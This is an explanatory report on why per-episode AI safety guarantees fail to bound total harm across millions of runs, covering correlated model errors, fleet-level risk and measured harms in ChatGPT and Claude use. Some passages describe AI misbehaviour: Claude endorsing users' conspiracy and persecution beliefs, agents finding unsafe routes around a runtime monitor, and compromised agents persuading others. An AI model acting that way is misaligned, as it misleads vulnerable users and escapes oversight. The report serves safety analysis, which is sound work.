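# Safety limits on the total harm of many AI runs, users and deployments

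## What does a safety guarantee for one episode cover?

A safety limit on total harm caps the combined harm from all runs of an AI system, across every user and deployment, in a stated period. Most AI safety guarantees limit only what can happen in one conversation, one coding task or one car trip, and don't limit the total harm from several million of them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that even a very small failure rate can produce many failures over millions of uses.

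### Episodes, traces and safety properties

An episode is one run of a system, with a start and an end. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples, and contrasts them with tasks that have no natural end, such as process control. For a chatbot or a software agent, where an episode starts and ends is partly the developer's choice. A developer can count one message, one conversation or a week's work on a project as the episode, and a per-episode guarantee covers more when the episode is longer.

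A trace is the recorded sequence of states or events in one run. The fleet is all copies and sessions of a system in use, no matter who runs them.

Computer scientists define "safety" precisely. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set. Informally, a safety property forbids some "bad thing". Formally, P is a safety property if every execution outside P begins with a finite sequence of states that cannot be extended to an execution in P. The bad thing therefore happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone later. Alpern and Schneider contrast safety with liveness, which requires that something good eventually happens, such as the program finishing.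 No finite part of a run can violate a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) includes a policy that forbids a system from writing to the network after it has read from a file. This policy would suit a software agent with access to private documents. An auditor can prove a violation from the trace of a single run up to the first forbidden write, without looking at the agent's other runs. Clarkson and Schneider define a trace property as a requirement that each trace meets or fails on its own, and a hyperproperty as a requirement on a whole set of traces.

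A cap on the harm in one episode is also a safety property if harm only accumulates, because once the running total passes the cap, no later step can lower it. If a refund or repair counts against earlier harm, the total can fall again, so passing the cap partway through no longer proves that the episode will end above it. Whoever writes the cap therefore has to say whether it applies to gross or net harm.

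### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

AI researchers tend to use "safety" more broadly. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use it to mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whether or not these fit the formal definition. They argue that AI systems in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that testing alone cannot show that a system meets them. They propose an alternative with three parts.

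The first is a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions change the world. For each state and action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set rather than a single distribution allows for uncertainty that nobody can quantify. The second is a safety specification, which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) with a world model. That value could be the probability that nobody comes to harm. The third is a verifier, which computes or bounds the value. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permissible range.

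One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone produce pathogens or toxic chemicals, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. The system checks whether the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound for each sequence, so the guarantee covers one sequence at a time.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their output, from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, through ad hoc testing at level 1, up to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, meaning the true probability is no higher than the bound. A formal proof of safety is the special case in which the bound is zero.

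All of this holds only relative to the world model, which is a large qualification. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that at each step the model has a chance of at most q of being wrong, given that it was right up to then. If a verifier proves that a policy is safe for n steps in the model, the policy will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − q)^n. For q = 0.001, that bound is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000 steps, even though the proof has no flaw.

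The guarantee depends on a world model that covers every relevant effect, a specification that captures the harm people care about, and a verifier without errors. Großmann objects that a sufficiently accurate world model is itself a strong assumption, above all in open and changing environments. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They add that the most worrying loss-of-control scenarios involve AI systems that carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, good enough world models should be possible too. The first reply seems to me a fair answer to critics who prefer other methods, but stating a model's assumptions does not make the model accurate. The second applies only to harm that requires a plan. A system can do a little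 damage in each of a million conversations without planning anything, so its ability to cause that harm is not evidence that anyone can model the harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose ways to contain errors in the model. An operator can deploy the system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Monitors can check during operation whether the model's assumptions still hold, with a backup system ready to take over because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't simply be switched off. Limiting the deployment time also makes verification easier, which is one reason to expect guarantees for short runs first, but the definition doesn't restrict guarantees to short runs. A specification may include hyperproperties, and the authors want specifications to reflect society's criteria for acceptable risk, which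 can be stated as a yearly frequency of accidents of a given size.

The agenda has changed since 2024. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme on it that originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In May 2026 the programme's director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs at scale. A specification might be an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions as machines take over the search for proofs, and wants people to audit those carefully.

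*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for the plans of agents built on large language models, even for a single task. Runtime monitoring, which checks actions as the agent proposes them, is the most mature method, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In a study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This shows how a limit on each step can fail to make the whole task safe, but it is only one study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak.

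### Three forms of guarantee

Let N be the number of episodes and h_i the harm in episode i, in whatever unit suits the case: dollars, injuries, hours of lost service. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint. Three of them are enough here:

- A hard cap. The harm in the episode never exceeds ε, so h_i ≤ ε with probability 1.
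- A failure probability. The chance that the system enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode is at most p.
- A cap on expected harm. The average over all the ways the episode could go, E[h_i], is at most some number μ.

In the survey's versions of the first and third forms, harm late in an episode counts for less than harm early on, as is standard in reinforcement learning. The notation here gives each step full weight, which makes more sense for losses that somebody has to bear.

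A hard cap of ε puts the strictest limit on the size of harm. It also caps expected harm at ε, since the average of numbers no greater than ε is no greater than ε. But it still allows a system to do harm of up to ε in every episode.

A limit on the probability of failure restricts how often failures happen, but not how severe they are. A delivery robot with a failure probability of 0.001 per run may scratch a wall or injure a pedestrian when it fails. The guarantee also does not cover harm that falls short of its definition of "unsafe", however often that harm occurs.

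The cap on expected harm accounts for both frequency and size, but it guarantees little about any particular episode. If the cap μ is $100, a system that loses nothing in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and $100,000 in the remaining one complies, because its expected loss is exactly $100. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint on expected cost does not guarantee that every actual trajectory stays under the limit. The paper also has a theorem that, with high probability, every policy the learner selects satisfies the constraint on average. That probability concerns the learning process, so a single run under one of those policies can still exceed the limit.

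With a suitable choice of cost, a cap on an expectation can secure a failure probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on humanoid and aerial robots, shows how. Take an episode with T + 1 time steps and a permitted failure probability of p. Charge the system 1 − p/(T + 1) for each step in an unsafe state and −p/(T + 1) for each step in a safe one. Over the whole episode the charges sum to the number of unsafe steps minus p. If the expected sum is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most p. The probability of at least one unsafe step can be no larger than that expected number, so it too is at most p. (The result is exact when late steps count as much as early ones, and slightly weaker otherwise.)

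A limit on the probability of failure does not guarantee the same limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. Suppose a robot enters an unsafe state in one episode out of 1,000 and then stays there for 50 steps. Its failure probability is 0.001, but its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.05, fifty times as high. It meets a limit of p = 0.001 but violates the cost constraint that would have guaranteed that limit. To interpret a claim that a system is "safe with 99.9% probability", a reader therefore has to know which event the probability refers to and whether anyone has limited the damage in the other 0.1% of cases.

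### Where the episode starts

All three forms assume something about the state of the world when the episode begins. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, an episode has a fixed length and its first state comes from a given probability distribution, and the guarantee holds for episodes that start that way. Textbook reinforcement learning also assumes, as *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains, that the environment resets after each episode to a standard starting state or a fresh draw from a standard distribution, and that the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended.

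Guarantees about ordinary computer programs can depend on the same kind of assumption. Alpern and Schneider's examples of safety properties include partial correctness, which means that a program never finishes in a wrong state if it started in a state that meets its precondition. A program that starts in any other state satisfies the property whatever it does.

A board game or simulator can be reset to the same starting state before each episode, but the real world usually can't. An agent that orders supplies leaves less money in the account and more stock in the warehouse, and the next order starts from there. If a developer has proved that no order overdraws an account holding at least $50,000, the proof no longer applies once earlier orders have taken the balance below that amount. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume such shifts will occur, since the use of powerful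 AI is itself likely to create new situations. If someone has written down the precondition, a runtime monitor can help by checking it before each episode.

### Fifty purchasing agents

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) gives the example of a company that runs fifty AI purchasing agents, one for each product line. Each agent may place supplier orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it may order. The company is willing to have $250,000 at risk in total over a trading day. On an ordinary day, the agents buy independently of one another and stay well within that amount. Then a supplier's price jumps, all fifty agents receive the same alert, and it is rational for each of them to buy immediately.

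Each order is one episode, so N = 50. Let h_i be the money that order i puts at risk, which we take to be its full price to keep the arithmetic simple. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler count only the loss that would remain after cancellation and recovery. The cap per episode is ε = $50,000. We assume the software enforcing the cap never fails, so the probability p of an order over the cap is zero. The company wants to keep the total within a budget of B = $250,000, so that h_1 + h_2 + … + h_50 ≤ B.

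Five orders at the $50,000 cap use up the whole budget B of $250,000. Fifty such orders come to $2.5 million, ten times what the company is willing to risk. Even if the orders are much smaller, fifty of them exceed B once their average is above $5,000, a tenth of the cap. Every agent has still complied with its rule, and someone checking any single trace would find nothing wrong, because the company's software limits the size of each order but not the total.

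## If every episode is safe, what follows for the total?

The cap on each purchasing agent's orders limited the company's exposure, but still allowed a total of $2.5 million, the number of orders times the cap. Every guarantee for single episodes limits the total in a similar way. That limit can be enough for a small fleet, but it is often too high to be useful for a large one, and it doesn't cover some kinds of harm at all.

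### Linear bounds and the union bound

With a hard cap, h_i ≤ ε in every episode. Adding up the N inequalities gives

h_1 + h_2 + … + h_N ≤ Nε.

If we know only that each episode does at most ε harm, we can't put a lower cap than Nε on the total harm of N episodes, because every episode might do the full ε. Caps on expected harm add up in the same way, so if the expected harm of each episode is at most μ, the expected total is at most Nμ.

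If each episode fails with probability at most p, the expected number of failures in N episodes is at most Np. To show this, let F_i be 1 if episode i fails and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of F_i is the probability that episode i fails, and the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. The episodes don't have to be independent. They can run on the same model, share data and fail for the same reason, as long as each episode's own probability of failure is at most p.

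By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, since the sum counts any overlap more than once. The chance of one or more failures in N episodes is therefore at most Np. For two episodes that each fail with probability 1%, the bound is 2%. The true figure is 1.99% if the episodes are independent and 1% if they always fail together. By Markov's inequality, the chance of k or more failures is at most Np/k.

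### One failure in a million conversations

Suppose a chatbot with ChatGPT's traffic causes serious harm in at most one conversation in a million. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. A plausible assumption is that each user has five conversations a week. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that some 700 million weekly users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. That is about 25 messages per user per week, which would make five conversations of five messages each.

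N is then 6 billion a week, and the bound Np allows 6,000 serious failures a week, or about 312,000 a year. If ten conversations per user is more realistic, these numbers double. The union bound on the probability of at least one failure in a week is also 6,000, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. To bring that bound down to 1%, the developer would need a p below about 1.7 in a trillion, which is 600,000 times stricter. Even if a hard cap prevents any conversation from costing anyone more than one cent, the total can still reach $60 million a week.

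Whether p can be multiplied by N also depends on which prompts p covers. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, estimates failure rates by sending a model the same prompt many times, so each rate applies to one model, one prompt and one temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. If a developer has shown that the failure rate is at most p for every prompt, multiplying by N is safe. If p is an average over a mix of prompts, Np is right only while users keep sending that mix. If more people start asking riskier questions, the total rises even though the model hasn't changed.

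### The number of episodes has no limit

The most obvious gap in a per-episode guarantee is that it doesn't limit N. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, so its audience grew by a third in the seven months to late September. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people also use the service more often over time. If p had stayed constant, expected failures would have risen by more than a third over those months. To keep the expected total constant, p has to fall as fast as N rises, and a developer who certifies one episode at a time has no reason to notice this.

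The system's own behaviour can also raise N. A single request may set off dozens of agent runs. Großmann mentions a more extreme case, in which an AI system that copies itself spreads one failure to many other systems.

The benefits grow with N as well, so a service with twice the users may reasonably have twice the failures when the people who bear the harm are the people who gain from the service. This argument is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, or on an institution that can absorb only a limited amount.

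### Harms that combine past a threshold

Großmann's example of such an institution is a public body that takes comments, applications or filings. Anyone could already submit hundreds of them, but the time and money required kept the numbers down. AI removes most of that time and expense.

Suppose an office can process 1,000 filings a day. If 45,000 AI-written filings arrive at 750 a day over 60 days, the office can process each one the day it arrives. If the same 45,000 arrive at 1,500 a day over 30 days, the office ends the month with a backlog of 15,000, or 15 days' work. Everyone who files then has to wait, including people who wrote their own filings. Each filing takes the same few minutes of staff time in both cases.

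The bound Nε still holds for the sum of the harms that each filing would do on its own, but that sum no longer equals the harm that occurs. An analyst could instead define h_i as the delay that filing i adds to the existing queue. These delays sum to the true total, but nobody can verify a cap on h_i by examining one episode, because the delay depends on how many other filings have come in.

### Harm in the relation between episodes

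Sometimes the harm depends on which episodes go together. Großmann describes a small hacking group that knows how to attack familiar systems and meets a target built on software it doesn't know. An AI system explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts existing code to the new environment. Each answer is permissible, and the same answers given to three strangers with ordinary jobs would probably have harmed nobody. Together, in the hands of this group, they may make the break-in possible. (Secret sharing, a technique from cryptography that splits a secret into pieces that reveal nothing individually, is the purest case.)

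Suppose 20 employers screen job applicants with AI, and each system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. A qualified person who applies to all 20 will be wrongly rejected twice on average. If the systems err independently, the chance that all 20 reject the same person is 1 in 10^20. If all 20 employers use the same model and it judges the person the same way each time, the chance is 10%. Each employer's error rate and the expected number of wrong rejections are the same in both cases, so a limit on either would not distinguish having to send a few extra applications from being excluded from a whole profession.

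*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper on shared errors, cites work suggesting that this kind of exclusion gets worse when many deployers adopt one foundation model, or models trained on the same data. It also cites a study of matching markets by Peng and Garg, who found that a shared evaluator can help applicants identify viable matches but increases the spread of outcomes for those at high risk. Uniform evaluation therefore has some benefits for applicants, and the case against it rests on what happens to those who are judged wrongly.

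### Starting states that get worse

Once earlier episodes have moved the world out of the approved starting states, for example because past orders drained the account, the per-episode guarantee no longer applies. The bound Np then fails too, because it requires p to hold for every episode.

Even a small chance of leaving the approved states can put many later tasks outside the guarantee. Suppose a coding agent works through a million tasks in sequence on the same software. When it starts a task from an approved state, its chance of failing is at most one in a million. Suppose each task also has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the software in a state the guarantee doesn't cover, without any visible failure, and nobody restores it. On average, about 368,000 of the million tasks will then start outside the guarantee. The developer calculated one expected failure for the whole series, but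 that calculation has no basis for those 368,000 tasks. If the operator restores an approved state after every 1,000 tasks, the average drops to about 500.

Restoring the state is possible for software but often not for a city or a market. Großmann cites a 2018 study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. A system sends more police to an area, they observe more crime there, and so the system sends still more police. Ensign and colleagues showed that this loop can keep escalating even if the police accurately record crime wherever they go. Each day's allocation may look reasonable given the data, but earlier allocations produced that data.

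### Failures with a common cause

Two fleets can have the same expected number of failures and very different chances of a disaster. What separates them is the correlation between failures, ρ. It is 0 if the failure of one episode gives no information about another, and 1 if the two always fail together. When every episode fails with probability p and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures is

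Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Each of the N episodes contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of ρp(1 − p). Because there are far more pairs than episodes, the covariances make up most of the variance in a large fleet even if ρ is tiny.

If one episode fails, a correlation of ρ raises the chance that any given other episode fails from p to p + ρ(1 − p). With p at one in a million and ρ at 0.001, that chance is about 0.1%, a thousand times p. In a fleet that runs a million episodes a day, a failure then comes with about 1,000 others on average, although most days have no failures.

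The extreme cases are full independence and a fleet in which all episodes fail together. Here p is one in a million in both:

| | A million independent episodes | A million episodes that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9999% |
| Chance of more than 10 failures | about 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
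| Chance of a million failures | practically zero | 1 in a million |

If a million episodes is one day's traffic, the independent fleet has at least one failure on 63% of days. Its operator can count the failures, look for their causes and improve the system. The other fleet averages about 2,700 years between bad days, and several years of clean records would not distinguish it from a fleet that never fails. By some standards it is safer, since it has no failures on almost every day. But it is worse if damage grows faster than the number of failures, or if people can cope with ten failures in a day but not with a million.

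Broadwater treats answers as independent trials, which is a practical approximation, and warns that the resulting estimates would understate the uncertainty if answers were correlated. The expected number of failures doesn't depend on independence, but any claim about how far the actual number may differ from the expected one does.

### How correlated are the errors of AI models?

Published measurements mostly concern models that answer the same questions. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. To interpret this, Begin and colleagues calculate an effective number of independent forecasters,

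N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which divides N by the same factor that inflates the variance above. Ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, and in the experiments the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 from 5 copies to 40.

Mixing models from different families reduced the correlation to 0.40, which is still high. Begin and colleagues also compared versions of the same model before and after preference optimisation, the training stage that teaches a model to favour answers people prefer. In the Tulu 3 models, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion, while accuracy improved. Training can thus make failures rarer while making the remaining ones more likely to coincide.

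Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The answers to some questions may have leaked into the training data, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

All such figures depend on the baseline used to decide how much agreement is excessive, and on the choice of models and questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models which both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree more often than chance, even if neither influences the other and they share no defect. This objection matters less for harm across a fleet than for research on the models themselves, because if thousands of people ask the same hard question in the same week, the failures happen together whatever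 their cause. The cause does affect the remedy, since adding a second model helps little if every model gets the question wrong.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Without supporting documents, the models chose an answer that could lead to significant clinical harm 12% of the time on average. These errors were concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst, between 53% and 97% of the models chose such an answer. When groups of three models voted, all three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions. A hospital that treated unanimous answers as safe would have no warning in those cases.

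None of this measures the correlation between unrelated episodes. A user asking about tax and another asking about knitting will hardly ever trigger the same fault, so ρ between their conversations may be close to zero. But in a fleet of a million, even a ρ of 0.001 multiplies the variance by about 1,000, and a test on a few hundred shared questions could not establish that ρ between ordinary conversations is lower than that.

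### A risk that a larger fleet does not dilute

Insurers and banks rely on having many policies or loans to make losses predictable, because independent losses average out. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) examines what happens to this reasoning when many AI agents share a model. Nagaraj and Lee, who both work at the US Federal Reserve, adapt a standard model of loan portfolios in which many borrowers depend on the same economy.

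Suppose that N agents each run one episode in some period, with harm

h_i = a_i J + ξ_i.

The symbols mean the following:

- J is a shock common to all agents, such as a fault in the shared model. It equals M with probability p_sys and 0 otherwise.
- a_i is how strongly the shock affects agent i. These values average 1 across the fleet.
- ξ_i is the harm peculiar to episode i, with mean μ_ξ. It is independent of the shock and of the other episodes.
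- τ sets how much of the tail to look at. The expected shortfall at level τ is the average loss in the worst 1 − τ of cases, so τ = 0.95 means the worst 5%.

Theorem 2.4 in their paper concerns the average harm per agent. If p_sys is no greater than 1 − τ, the expected shortfall of that average tends, as N grows, to

M·p_sys/(1 − τ) + μ_ξ.

As the fleet grows, the individual terms ξ_i average out to μ_ξ, but a shock does not average out because it hits the whole fleet at once. The average harm therefore approaches μ_ξ in periods without a shock and M + μ_ξ in periods with one. Shocks occur with probability p_sys, so periods with a shock make up a fraction p_sys/(1 − τ) of the worst 1 − τ of periods, and each shock adds M to the average harm.

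With M = 1, p_sys = 0.01 and τ = 0.95, shocks make up a fifth of the worst 5% of cases, so the expected shortfall tends to 0.2 + μ_ξ, while the expected harm is 0.01 + μ_ξ. Without a common shock, both would tend to μ_ξ. If harm is measured in dollars and the fleet runs a million episodes, a shock adds $1 million to the total when it happens. This raises the expected total by $10,000 and the average of the worst 5% of cases by $200,000. Nagaraj and Lee checked the formula by simulation with p_sys = 0.03 and μ_ξ = 0.15. The formula gives an expected shortfall of 0.75 for these values, compared with an expected harm of 0.18, and the simulation gave 0.752 for a fleet of 2,048 agents.

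As with the purchasing agents, every episode can stay within its own limit. For example, a shock that costs each agent $1 is within a cap of $2.

Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single foundation model in advance. How much this helps depends on the chosen tail. Suppose an operator splits the same traffic equally between two models, each with an independent 1% chance of a shock. At τ = 0.95, the expected shortfall doesn't change, because shocks are half as large but about twice as frequent, and they all still fall within the worst 5% of cases. At τ = 0.99, the part due to shocks drops from 1 to about 0.5. The benefit is limited to the rarest outcomes. It also requires the two models to fail independently, which the correlations between different companies' models give reason to doubt.

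The theorem also treats the shock as an accident, but an attacker can choose when to cause one. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a shared model is an attractive target because the gain from an exploit can grow with the number of agents while the effort needed to find it stays the same. If so, p_sys itself may rise with the size of the fleet.

### Agents that respond to one another

Theorem 2.16 adds interaction between the agents by increasing each agent's harm by a fraction λ of the other agents' average harm, where 0 ≤ λ < 1. The fleet's average harm then equals its average without interaction plus λ times the fleet's average harm, so interaction multiplies the average by 1/(1 − λ). The expected shortfall grows by the same factor. With λ = 0.5, the factor is 2, and the 0.2 + μ_ξ of the example becomes 0.4 + 2μ_ξ.

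Expected harm also doubles, so this result is less alarming than it may look. Without a common shock, a large fleet's expected shortfall would still equal its mean. Interaction at a constant λ increases the harm but does not make it less predictable. Nagaraj and Lee therefore caution that anyone who calls communication between agents a systemic risk in itself has to explain what risk it amplifies.

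Theorem 2.18 gives one possible explanation. The agents share no model and no direct shock, and all the ξ_i are independent, but λ rises from λ_0 in calm periods to λ_1 in periods of stress, which occur with probability p_sys. The average harm of a large fleet tends to μ_ξ/(1 − λ_0) in calm periods and to μ_ξ/(1 − λ_1) under stress. With μ_ξ = 0.1, λ_0 = 0 and λ_1 = 0.8, these limits are 0.1 and 0.5. For p_sys = 0.01 and τ = 0.95, the expected shortfall is 0.18 and the expected harm is 0.104. The agents' failures are correlated only because they all start to follow one another at the same time, so running every agent on a different model would not help. Dividing the fleet into groups that interact only internally would help if each group met stress at a different time, which is unlikely in a crisis that affects a whole market.

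All the parameter values in the paper are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee say the central open problem is fitting them to data from deployed systems. They also say it is a conjecture that responsiveness rises under stress. The nearest evidence they cite is a 2025 experiment in which Hansen and Lee repeated a classic study of herding among financial professionals, using language models instead. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, against 46–51% for the professionals, which suggests a low λ. When instructed to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd in situations where that was profitable, so operators have some control over λ through the instructions they write. Nobody has yet tested whether λ rises under time pressure or with conflicting information, and Theorem 2.18 has no practical force if it doesn't.

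Failures can also spread from one agent to the next. Nagaraj and Lee model this like an epidemic, whose spread depends on the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises. Outbreaks die out if this number is below 1, but above 1 a single outbreak can reach a sizeable share of the fleet. Suppose the number is 0.8 for technical routes, such as shared credentials, and 0.4 for persuasion, in which a compromised agent asks another to do something harmful. Together they give 1.2, and an outbreak can reach about 31% of the fleet, but an operator who audits only the technical routes would find 0.8 and expect any outbreak to die out. Adding the numbers assumes that an agent persuaded to do something harmful can then spread the technical exploit too. If it can pass on only the persuasive message, the larger number determines whether the outbreak grows, and at 0.8 it dies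 out.

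## What thinly spread harms have been measured in deployed AI systems?

Thinly spread harm is too small or too rare to breach a limit on any one episode, but large in total. Researchers have measured two forms. In one, a few conversations go badly, but so rarely that an ordinary test would probably miss them. In the other, each episode is acceptable on its own but the set is harmful, as when twenty employers all reject the same applicant. The evidence on rare bad conversations comes from AI companies' records of real use. Most of the evidence on harmful sets comes from experiments, along with one large study of hiring software in use.

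### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress when they use it. The last column below converts these rates into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users. That figure is cited in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

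| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people fall into more than one row, so adding up the last column would count them more than once. The suicide figure for messages is broader than the one for users because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. At the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September 2026, the same rates would mean 840,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with possible suicidal plans. But the rates may have changed, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improve and its users' behaviour changes.

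OpenAI used written guides to the signs of each condition, which outside clinicians reviewed. It did not state how many conversations it sampled or how often its detection system errs, and even small errors can distort the estimate for something this rare. If 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in 2,000 other users would flag 0.113% of all users, and 44% of those flagged would be false alarms.

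A larger problem is that these figures do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. As OpenAI points out, every society has people with these symptoms. The figures count someone who was ill before using ChatGPT the same as someone whose delusions grew over months of conversation. To separate the two, a researcher would need a comparison group, such as similar people who don't use a chatbot, or users randomly assigned to different versions of the model and followed over time. Without one, we can't even tell whether 0.07% is higher than the rate among non-users.

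OpenAI has more control over how the model replies. The company estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of undesired responses in real traffic by 65% in conversations about severe mental health symptoms, 65% in those about suicide, and about 80% in those about emotional reliance. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would not show how many received a bad answer, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to draw bad responses. That number remains unknown because OpenAI published only the relative reduction for real traffic.

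A clinician reading one of these transcripts could often recognise the crisis and judge the reply, although the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The clinician could not tell from the transcript what the person would have done without the reply.

### Conversations that distort beliefs and decisions

Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, looked for a subtler harm, disempowerment, in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom shows someone's deeper values, so they mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. For example, they rate the potential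 for reality distortion as severe when Claude confirms a user's belief in a government plot against them.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. If the rating was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written.

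Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs that the user had acted in a way their own values would not have supported appeared in 0.018%. Some users ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The number of people involved depends on how often the same users return. Over a week, it would be about 530,000 if every such conversation came from a different person, but 76,000 if the same people came back daily. Rates may also differ between chatbots, because the models behave differently and attract different users.

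The classifiers add some uncertainty. The filter missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations it should have kept. Over 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A moderate case rated as severe still counts as agreement, and if moderate cases are much more common than severe ones, a few such mistakes could inflate the severe rate considerably. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating the rates as precise, and they think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, since people may never return to the conversation to say they regret something. That seems right to me, but false alarms would raise the figures.

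Rates also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of use. A safety test that samples mostly coding requests would find a low rate because it would include few of the conversations where the potential is higher.

User ratings wouldn't have revealed the problem either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Users who regretted an action gave lower ratings, presumably because they knew something had gone wrong. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma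 and colleagues can't say whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. If the rise reflects ordinary use, total harm is growing faster than the number of conversations.

A reader can often recognize a severe case from one transcript, for example when Claude declares a persecution story "CONFIRMED". But these cases are so rare that a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 47% chance of containing no case of severe reality distortion potential. As with OpenAI's figures, there is also no comparison group. Many users in these conversations already held the belief and asked Claude to validate it, so estimating Claude's effect would require a comparison with similar users whose chatbot answered differently. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could not track a user whose beliefs shifted a little in each of fifty conversations,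 none of which would look severe.

### Better stories that resemble one another

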